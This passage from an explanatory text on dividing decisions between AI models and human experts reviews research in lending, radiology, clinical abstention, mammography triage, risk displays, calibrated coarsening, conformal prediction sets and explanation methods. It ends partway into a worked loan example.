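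Fact-checking treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but a lender can use the same method with costs in place of accuracy. Let $H(x)$ be the average cost of officers' mistakes on applications with a displayed default risk of $x$. With the costs above, an application should go to an officer when

$$H(x) + 30 < \min\{5000x,\; 1000(1-x)\}.$$

Estimating $H(x)$ takes time because loans have to mature. The lender also has to keep sending officers a few applications from the automated range, or it won't know whether the officers have become better than the model there. It also has to approve a few applications that it would normally refuse, to see how those loans turn out.

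### When a person's extra information has value

The fact-checkers could add information because they could search the web and GPT-4o could not. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tested whether professionals have a similar advantage. The 227 radiologists in the experiment read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The history included the reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

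Seeing the patient's history reduced the average gap between radiologists' probabilities and the reference diagnosis by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

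The researchers attribute the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the prediction only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and they treated it as independent evidence although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Underweighting alone could only make the predictions less useful, but counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist's decisions worse than if she had never seen the prediction.

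For one condition, airspace opacity, the researchers calculated the best way to divide the cases, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the prediction. This differs from the fact-checking result, where predictions on uncertain cases did no harm, so a hospital cannot assume that showing a prediction is harmless. The radiology figures come from an AI published in 2019, and a newer one would decide more of the cases. The experiment also considered one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist who opens a scan for one reason may notice something else.

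In lending, the extra information often comes from a conversation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that a Chinese company made to small businesses in 2024. A model used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve each loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. One of 24 loan officers then spoke to the applicant online, usually for about half an hour, and made the final decision. The loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the model. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

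Officers added more value when their notes contained soft information, which is hard to put into a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why a lawsuit or a strange cash flow had occurred. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the busiest hours of the day. Each of these associations was small compared with the variation between loans. In July 2024, the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, soft information became more valuable and conflicts of interest did less damage, but the losses linked to fatigue and distrust of the model grew.

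The study cannot show that officers are good at spotting people who will default. On average, they approved larger and longer loans at lower interest rates than the model recommended, and most of the difference in profit came from loan size. Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the model's terms. They had no records of refused applications, and very few borrowers failed to repay their principal. The evidence on soft information is more useful for dividing cases, because it suggests that a lender should consider both how risky an application is and whether it raises a question that a conversation could answer. An application with an 8% default risk and an unexplained lawsuit may deserve an officer's time more than a straightforward one with a 12% risk.

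### When the model withholds its prediction

*Abstention* means that the model withholds its prediction on a case and tells the user so. This seems safe when the model may be wrong, because the user should then decide as well as she would have without the model. Developers often build this assumption into their simulations by using clinicians' unaided accuracy from old records for every case on which the model abstains.

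Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. The clinicians read cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have several at once. For each cause, the clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment.

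Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to a version that abstained on some of them. When it abstained, the screen displayed "the model defers to you" and still showed the predictions for the patient's other possible causes. The table gives results for the affected decisions, those on which the abstaining version withheld its prediction.

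| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the model abstained, clinicians regained part of the accuracy they had lost with the wrong predictions. They were still seven points less accurate than when unaided, but this difference was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment returned almost to its original level. Missed treatment stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and was significantly above the unaided rate. A simulation that assumed clinicians perform as they do unaided when the model abstains would not have shown this increase. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error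 in this condition.

Clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, or focused on the causes that had a visible prediction because those came to mind more easily. Before starting, everyone in the abstention group had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction could have been positive or negative, so a brief warning was evidently not enough. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, compared with two points among those who had. This suggests that practice helps, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

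The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A system in clinical use would have to be guided by the model's uncertainty instead, so it would show some confident mistakes and withhold more correct predictions. The results therefore measure how clinicians react to abstention under conditions more favourable than a hospital could arrange. The comparison with unaided work is also less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups, because the unaided cases always came first and fatigue could have affected the later ones.

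Whether a hospital should have the model abstain depends on the alternative. Abstention reduced unnecessary treatment compared with showing wrong predictions, and left missed treatment about the same. But it increased missed treatment on the affected decisions compared with having no AI, and the hospital would have to weigh this against the benefit of correct predictions elsewhere. The experiment did not test hiding all of a patient's predictions when one is doubtful, which would at least avoid drawing attention to the causes still on the screen.

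Language models can decide when to hand a case to a person, but different models decide very differently. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic patients at four stages, with between a quarter and all of the evidence revealed. At each stage, the model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. The models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. One model, Qwen, asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had everything. Compared with a version of Qwen that could only diagnose or abstain, the version that could also ask made fewer wrong diagnoses but also missed some correct ones. A hospital that lets a language model decide when to defer is therefore using a threshold it did not set, and it needs to measure that threshold.

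Users can also decide when to let an AI act alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players whose AI teammates could answer certain questions without consulting them. If an AI kept making mistakes, its team could mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs on, but 73% of muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight. Loan officers get much slower feedback than quiz players, so a lender should use its records to decide which cases to leave to the model, rather than rely on officers to notice that the model has become unreliable.

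### Breast-screening triage

The largest tests of dividing work between a model and people have been in breast screening. Traditionally, two radiologists read each mammogram. Few of the women screened have cancer, so the second reading rarely changes the result, and a programme can save a lot of work by reserving second readings for the mammograms most likely to need them.

Swedish researchers tried this in a randomised trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The score therefore determined only whether a scan got a second reading, and a radiologist looked at every woman's scan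 before she received a result. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the triage from the effect of the marks.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan has appeared clear. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports 82 over two years among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the group with ordinary double reading. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, making the AI group's rate 12% lower. But the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth. The results therefore do not establish that AI support cuts interval cancers by 12%. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior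 to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) accurately reports that AI-supported screening was not worse than double reading by more than a margin set in advance.

Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers at screening, detecting 338 of the 420 in their group (80%), compared with 262 of 355 (74%) under double reading. False-positive rates were similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing tumours that would have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. For a screening programme, the strongest result is that the AI could cut reading work by nearly half without a detectable increase in missed cancers.

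The German study PRAIM tested a different division of work. Its software labelled scans as normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and gave no prediction on the rest. Radiologists still read every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, 260,739 of them with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

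PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the scans they used it on may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* notes that the researchers left interval cancers to a follow-up, so the published results do not show whether the confident "normal" labels led radiologists to miss cancers.

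Those labels could support much more delegation than MASAI tested. *PRAIM*, an account by Vara, the company that makes the software, states that more than half of the scans received a "normal" label and that detection would have improved even if no radiologist had reviewed them. The second claim is calculated from scans that radiologists did read. It counts only the cancers that the study's screening found, so it leaves out any that both the software and the radiologists missed. A programme that wanted to stop reading these scans would first need the interval-cancer results, and then a trial in which radiologists did not read them.

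An AI's score threshold may need recalibrating for local scans before the AI decides which ones get a second reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's mammography AI. On 115,973 old mammograms, the AI found 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. In a simulation, using it as the second reader reduced reading time by 32%. Researchers then ran it alongside normal care at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect any decisions. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed recalibration. If the AI had already been choosing which scans got a second reading, the wrong threshold would have sent radiologists too many scans or too few.

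## Choosing how to show risk and uncertainty

When an institution sends a person a case along with the model's prediction, it has to choose how to show that prediction. Suppose a calibrated model estimates that a patient has an 8% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. Software could show this in any of the first six ways below. The seventh, a prediction set, suits a diagnosis better than a risk.

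| Form | Example | What it keeps | What it loses | A possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 8% | The exact estimate | The group it describes | The risk is 8% a year |
| Frequency | 8 in 100 people like you | The estimate and the group | Very little | The 100 people resemble me in every way |
| Icon array | 100 figures, 8 of them shaded | The people who stay well as well as those who do not | Space on the screen | The position of the shaded figures means something |
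| Words | "Low risk" | A general impression | The number | My idea of "low" is the same as the doctor's |
| Interval | 5% to 12% | How uncertain the estimate is | Simplicity | The ends are the best and worst cases |
| Risk band | Below 10% | The side of a cut-off | The distance from it | Everyone in the band has the same risk |
| Prediction set | "Angina or acid reflux" | The plausible answers | How likely each one is | Nothing else is possible |

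### Percentages, frequencies and icon arrays

A percentage is compact, and a doctor can compare it directly with her threshold for treatment. A frequency adds the group the number describes, for example "of 100 people with the same recorded characteristics, about 8 will have a heart attack." Calling this group "people like you" can mislead, because its members match the patient only on the model's inputs. If the model does not use family history, a man whose father and brother both died young has good reason to think he differs from the other 99.

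Frequencies are most useful when the reader has to combine a result with a base rate. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a model flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. A doctor who reads these percentages may conclude that a flagged patient has an 80% chance of disease. Counts make this mistake harder to make. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have the disease, and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who do not have it, so 40 of the 135 flagged patients, or about 30%, have the disease. Counts that include the base rate in this way are called *natural frequencies*.

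Cao and colleagues tested showing a model's uncertainty as frequencies in a skin-cancer screening task. According to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), this format helped users adjust how much they relied on the model and made them less inclined to favour their own first impression. Users' age and familiarity with statistics also affected how well they decided, so a format that works for a hospital's doctors may not work for its patients.

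An icon array shows a frequency as a picture. For an 8% risk, it shows both the 8 people who become ill and the 92 who stay well, while a reader given only "8%" has to work out the 92 herself. Icon arrays become unwieldy for small risks, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 needs 1,000 figures. Frequencies in words or pictures are easier to compare when they share a denominator. A patient can see at once that 8 in 100 is twice 4 in 100, but has to do some arithmetic to compare 1 in 12 with 1 in 25.

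### Words and intervals

Phrases such as "low risk" are easy to read, but readers interpret them as different probabilities. If one doctor takes "low" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 10%, they may treat the same patient differently without knowing why. An institution can reduce this problem by defining each phrase as a fixed range of calibrated probabilities and printing the predicted probability beside it.

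Verbal warnings can help people reject an AI's mistakes if they appear when the AI is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task in which a person described a piece and an AI chose one to place. The person giving the instructions could not see the AI's choice, only its message. With the original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on wrong moves, they accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

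However, the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed those expressions of doubt. In another version, the AI's own uncertainty estimate determined where they went, and the warnings could then do more harm than good. That estimate scored about 0.55 at separating wrong moves from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Diagnosis is very different from placing puzzle pieces, but the same problem arises because a phrase like "I'm not certain" persuades people whether or not it is based on a sound probability.

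An interval expresses a different kind of uncertainty from the probability. Even if a hospital knew that a patient's risk was exactly 8%, nobody could tell whether he would be among the 8 in 100 patients affected. An interval of 5% to 12% expresses doubt about the 8%, perhaps because the model was trained on few patients his age. More data would narrow the interval but would not show whether he will be affected. The interval matters most when the doctor can still gather evidence. If she treats patients whose risk is above 10%, an interval of 7% to 9% gives her little reason to order another test, whereas one of 3% to 20% may justify it.

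An interval gives a range of likely outcomes for a quantity. An investor might see that a pool of loans will probably lose between 6% and 11%, and a ward manager might see that Tuesday's night shift will probably need four to seven nurses. Rollwagen and colleagues gave nurses and shift planners a working prototype that forecast care demand and staff absences over 30 days, with 95% intervals. Participants often misinterpreted the intervals and became less confident in their decisions.

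A planner who sees a wide interval should feel less sure, so lower confidence is not a fault in itself. The misreading is more worrying, especially because the participants were the professionals the researchers had designed the tool for. The researchers had drawn the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the result is about how people read intervals, not how good the forecasts were. A plainer wording, such as "on 19 days out of 20 like this one, the ward needs four to seven nurses", would at least make clear that the number needed can fall outside the range.

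### Why a less detailed signal can lead to better decisions

Risk bands are already common. The software that the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac provide to lenders sorts applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) point out in *Calibrated Coarsening* that designers usually choose such bands by rule of thumb. They propose dividing the predictions into a few bands at cut-offs chosen to improve the user's decisions, a method they call *calibrated coarsening*.

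A band contains less information than the exact probability, so someone who reasoned perfectly would never make better decisions with it. But it can help people who give the model too little weight. Suppose a loan specialist earns the same for each correct decision, whether she approves or refuses, so she should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay. The model has already used everything in the file, so the best decision is always to follow it. But she averages the model's probability with her own estimate. A two-band display shows her only whether the model's probability is above or below 50%. She knows that probabilities above 50% average 80% and those below average 30%, so she averages her estimate with 80% or 30% instead of the exact probability.

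| Model's probability of repayment | Her own estimate | Her conclusion from the exact probability | Her conclusion from the band | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 47.5%, refuse | 60%, approve | Approve |
| 45% | 65% | 55%, approve | 47.5%, refuse | Refuse |
| 10% | 80% | 45%, refuse | 55%, approve | Refuse |

For the first two applicants, the band groups a borderline prediction with stronger ones, so the specialist gives it more weight and changes to the right decision. For the third, the band makes a strong warning look weaker, and she makes a mistake that the exact figure would have prevented. Showing a band instead of the exact figure therefore improves decisions overall if cases like the first two are more common than cases like the third. It also doesn't deceive the user, because "above 50%" is true, whereas exaggerating the displayed confidence gives the user a false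 number.

The cut-off should be the point where the model alone would switch from refusing to approving applicants, which in this example is a 50% chance of repayment. If the cut-off were raised to 52%, applicants between the two values would get the message "below", and specialists who follow the message would refuse them. This would make decisions worse on average, because slightly more than half of these applicants would repay. Lowering the cut-off to 48% would also make decisions worse, because specialists would approve people who are slightly more likely to default than to repay.

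Moving the cut-off also changes what each message implies, and therefore who follows it. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best cut-off is still close to the model's own switching point, provided that a small move doesn't change many people's willingness to follow the message and that the cases in which people follow it resemble the cases as a whole. The switching point depends on costs. The lender in the previous section, for whom a default costs five times as much as refusing a good borrower, would put its cut-off at a default risk of one in six, or an 83% chance of repayment.

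Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea with 150 American loan specialists, 149 of whom are in the final data. They had an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The applications were split into five blocks of ten, each with a different display, and the blocks appeared in random order. The specialists knew that about 66% of the applicants had repaid on time.

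| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists did 4 points better with the middle cut-off than with the exact probability, and 6 points better than with no AI. After adjustment for differences between the applications, the advantage over the exact probability shrank to 2.9 points but remained statistically significant. The cut-offs at 30% and 70% were no better than no prediction, so the benefit depended on where the cut-off was, not just on having fewer categories. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the middle cut-off than with the exact probability.

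If a lender let its staff choose their own display, they would often choose a different one. When offered a choice, 69 specialists asked for the exact probability, 45 for a two-band signal and 35 for no AI. When asked to set a cut-off, many chose one above 50%. The benefit also differed between men and women, who were about equally accurate without AI. The middle cut-off raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points but women's by only 2.6. Using a statistical model of the specialists' behaviour, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist a personal cut-off would add another 2.5 points.

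### When coarsening stops helping

These gains depend on the specialists having had no useful information that the model lacked, as Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge. The model had access to every detail the specialists saw, and once its probability was known, their own opinions did not help to predict repayment. Following the model every time would have been right in 82% of cases, so even with the best display the specialists were 8 percentage points less accurate than automation. Dreyfuss and Hoong respond that law and liability often require a person to make the final decision, and in those cases a two-band signal limits the loss of accuracy. If no person is required, their result supports delegating the decision to the model more strongly than it supports using any display.

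People with useful information of their own need to know how strong the model's evidence is. Suppose a loan officer learns from a phone call that an applicant's recent lawsuit was a mistake and has been dropped. This news should probably change the decision if the model's probability of repayment is 48%, but probably not if it is 10%. If the display shows only "below 50%", she can't distinguish between these cases.

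In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where participants could search the web and the model could not, coarsening the probability to three risk levels neither helped nor hurt. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference from the loan experiment to what the people in each experiment knew, but the displays also differed. Fact-checkers saw each level as a probability, the average for its band, to avoid effects of wording. Loan specialists saw "Yes" or "No" followed by the cut-off, which reads more like a recommendation. Some of the 4-point gain may have come from that wording rather than from the coarser information.

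Theory suggests that whether seeing a model's signal helps a user depends heavily on how much her evidence overlaps with the model's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own even where the two overlap. If the overlap is small, she always gains from seeing the AI's signal. If it is larger, a weak AI makes her decisions worse because she counts the shared evidence twice, so the designer should withhold the signal. If the AI is sufficiently capable, the benefit of seeing its signal outweighs the harm from double counting.

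Braghieri's *Paternalistic Information Design* (2026) analyses medical reports and AI-assisted lending. It finds that giving a biased reader less detailed information can sometimes lead them to the best decisions, but proves that bias is hardest to correct this way for decisions where information is most valuable. An institution should therefore be cautious about hiding detail from a surgeon deciding whether to operate, even if a two-band signal works well for routine loans.

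Before adopting bands, a lender can compare them with exact probabilities on its own past applications. If officers who see exact probabilities do no better than the model alone in any range, their judgement probably adds little, and a band at the cost-based cut-off is worth trying. Either way, the software should keep the exact probability on file, because a colleague with different costs would need a different cut-off.

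### Building a prediction set

A risk band simplifies a single probability. When there are many possible answers, such as the diagnoses that could explain a rash, a model can instead give a *prediction set*, a list of plausible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. For example, a hospital could build sets that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. The usual method is split conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each answer a score.

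1. Collect 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. The result is the *nonconformity score*, which is high when the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose nonconformity score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

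If the model gives a new patient's four possible diagnoses probabilities of 62%, 21%, 12% and 5%, the set contains the first two. In general, with $n$ past cases and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the hospital takes the score in position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

Suppose the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, so that any order of the 100 cases was equally likely. The nonconformity score of his true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes his true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

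### Why 90% is an average

The 90% is how often the set contains the true diagnosis over many patients, and the chance for one patient can be very different. The table shows four patients with the same 15% cut-off. If the model's probabilities are right for these patients, the last column is the chance that each patient's set contains the true diagnosis.

| Probabilities of the possible diagnoses | Diagnoses in the set | Chance that the set is right |
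|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1 | 97% |
| 62%, 21%, 12%, 5% | 2 | 83% |
| 30%, 27%, 23%, 20% | 4 | 100% |
| 44%, 14%, 14%, 14%, 14% | 1 | 44% |

The last patient's set is the most troubling, because it contains a single diagnosis only as a result of the remaining probability being spread over four others that each just miss the cut-off. His doctor sees one diagnosis, just as she does for the first patient, and would naturally take it as a sign of confidence. If eight diagnoses were equally likely, at 12.5% each, the set would be empty. Hullman and colleagues describe alternative scores that add up the probabilities from the most likely answer downwards, so that list length follows difficulty more closely. They also note that published work sometimes calls the sets "personalized", which the guarantee does not justify.

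The rate also depends on which 99 cases the hospital collected. About two-thirds of such samples would give a long-run rate between 87% and 93%, and quadrupling the number of cases would halve this spread. If the patients change, for instance because the hospital opens a screening clinic, the guarantee no longer applies until the hospital collects new cases.

An average coverage rate can be most misleading for rare diseases. If 98% of patients have common conditions that the prediction sets include 92% of the time, and the other 2% have an aggressive cancer that the sets never include, the overall rate is still just over 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studied this problem using photographs of thousands of plant and animal species, many of them rare. The standard method produced small sets but covered some species poorly. Setting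 a separate cut-off for each species covered them well but made the sets extremely large.

The list is long because, at a 90% target, the method needs at least nine past cases of a disease before it can set a cut-off for it. With fewer, it can guarantee the target only by listing that disease for every patient. Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that divides each probability by the disease's base rate before applying the cut-off. A cancer with a 5% probability and a 1% base rate then scores 5, while a common condition with a 21% probability and a 25% base rate scores 0.84. The cancer moves to the top of the list because this patient's evidence makes it five times as likely as usual. Ding and colleagues also offer a way to give particular diseases more weight, which a hospital could use for those it most wants to avoid missing.

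### Whether prediction sets help people decide

Hullman and colleagues object that nobody has defined how a person should use a prediction set. A doctor can compare a calibrated probability with her threshold for acting. A prediction set gives her no such number and doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so she has to invent a strategy. One theoretical result shows that sets are ideal for someone who wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible, but a busy doctor cannot treat every patient that cautiously.

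The cut-off is also unrelated to harm. In the worked example, it left out a diagnosis with a 12% probability. If that diagnosis is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the doctor would order a biopsy at anything above 5%, the set omits the diagnosis she most needed to see. The hospital could aim for 99% instead of 90%, but this would make the lists longer for everyone, and the cut-off would still not account for how harmful a mistake would be.

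Despite these objections, sets have helped people in experiments. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people on three tasks: recognising objects photographed from odd angles, naming the emotion in an online comment and classifying a name in a sentence. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets, which varied in length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the correct answer about equally often. In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets than with the lists of three.

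Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the length of a set as a sign of uncertainty. But the conformal sets contained only 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average, so a simpler explanation for people's better performance may be that they had fewer wrong answers to choose from. The trial also had no group that saw the single most likely answer or the probabilities, which a set would replace in most clinics. It therefore shows that a list of varying length is better than a fixed one, but does not answer Hullman and colleagues' main objection. It also did not measure how serious different errors were, since mistaking a chair for a stool counted the same as any other mistake.

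Prediction sets seem most suitable when there are too many possible answers to consider and the user can check each candidate herself, as when a dermatologist compares a rash with reference images. A hospital that uses them should show the probability beside each item and add any dangerous diagnosis whose probability exceeds the doctor's threshold for action. A busy doctor can then use the list to notice possibilities she might have overlooked and still have the information she needs to choose between them.

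### Reporting how the model did on similar cases

A display can also describe the model's track record. Vendors often give its overall accuracy, such as "this system is correct 80% of the time". *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this overall figure with more specific information in an experiment with 272 Americans. Participants read short descriptions of people in California, including their age, education and type of work, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned the right answer after each. The AI was right in exactly 80% of cases.

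| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

To calculate the figure for similar people, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would be right or wrong. The tree grouped people by their characteristics, and the display showed the percentage of each group that the AI had classified correctly, such as 82.5%.

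Showing the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve decisions, because the same 80% appeared beside every prediction and could not help people tell a good one from a bad one. Seeing this figure made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Showing its accuracy on similar cases more than doubled the odds that people would follow a correct prediction, compared with showing the prediction alone. Showing confidence scores had about the same effect. People who saw either of these were significantly more accurate than people without AI and slightly more accurate than the AI itself.

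The evidence for similar-case accuracy is still modest. Its 2.5-point advantage over the bare prediction could be due to chance, because each group had only about 55 people. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The confidence score, which most models produce anyway, did at least as well as similar-case accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Poelitz and colleagues, confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

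Both kinds of information can also mislead people. Behzad and colleagues could measure this because of how they chose the AI's eight errors. On four of them, the confidence score and the similar-case accuracy were both below 80%, rightly suggesting caution. On the other four, both were misleadingly high. Showing a low similar-case figure cut the odds that people would accept the wrong prediction by about 45%, while showing a high one raised them by almost 90%. Showing the confidence score cut the odds by about 40% when it was low and nearly tripled them when it was high.

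*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to make recommendations for physicians, and describes the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this. On those errors, people who saw the figure were more likely to accept the wrong prediction than people who saw the prediction alone. They may have accepted it less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also members of the public judging incomes, and they received immediate feedback, which few physicians get.

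A hospital may still have good reasons to show how often a model was right in similar cases. "Correct in 33 of 40 patients like this one" is easier to understand than a confidence score, and an auditor can check it against records. It can also show that the model is overconfident. If a model is 95% confident about a patient but has been right about only 70% of similar patients, its probabilities are probably too high for that group, and the developers should recalibrate them.

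As with recalibration, the hospital has to use cases that the model did not see in training. In the experiment, the AI was correct for 90% of the people it had trained on but only 80% of new ones. The groups must also be large enough to give a reliable estimate of accuracy. With 33 correct out of 40, the model's true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 68% to 91%. Showing the counts lets a doctor see how little evidence there is. A narrower definition of "similar" will leave her with even fewer cases to judge from.

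## Deciding whether to explain a prediction, and how

A model's record on similar cases shows users how often it is likely to be right, but not why it rated this patient as high risk or refused this borrower. Software can add an explanation, but this takes up screen space and time to read, and may not improve decisions. Of the 13 clinical studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured the effect of explanations on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. An institution therefore has to decide whether an explanation is worth showing and which question it should answer.

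### How software makes explanations

A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, starts with the prediction for an average case. It swaps in this person's real inputs one at a time and records how much each swap changes the prediction. The effect of one input can depend on which others have already changed, so SHAP averages over every possible order. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's prediction for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that methods like these only approximate how the model reached its prediction.

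A heat map does something similar for an image, by colouring the regions that affected the prediction most. One way to make it is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Another is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the prediction changes. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) notes that heat maps show which region was important but not what the model detected there. A red patch over the left lung could mark fluid, a tumour or the edge of an electrode.

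Software can also show past cases that resemble the new one. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a tool for loan officers, ProtoDash, that finds past customers with similar profiles whose repayment records match the model's prediction for the applicant. But if the model predicts default, the officer sees similar customers who defaulted, so the examples support the prediction even when it is wrong. A list of the 20 most similar customers, regardless of outcome, might show her that 15 repaid.

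A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The software searches through altered versions of the case, preferring those that change few inputs, and only slightly. For a scan, it needs a second model to generate the altered image, and Nicolson and colleagues warn that there is little guarantee the image will be medically plausible.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
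|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs moved this prediction away from the average? | What would change the decision? |
| Heat map | Which parts of the image affected the prediction most? | What did the model detect there? |
| Similar cases | What happened to people like this one? | Are they alike in the ways that matter? |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to differ for another decision? | Would that change reduce the real risk? |

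### One refused applicant

Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, the share of an applicant's monthly income that goes on debt payments and the number of payments she has recently missed:

$$\text{log-odds of default} = -3.2 + 3 \times (\text{debt-to-income ratio}) + 0.5 \times (\text{missed payments}).$$

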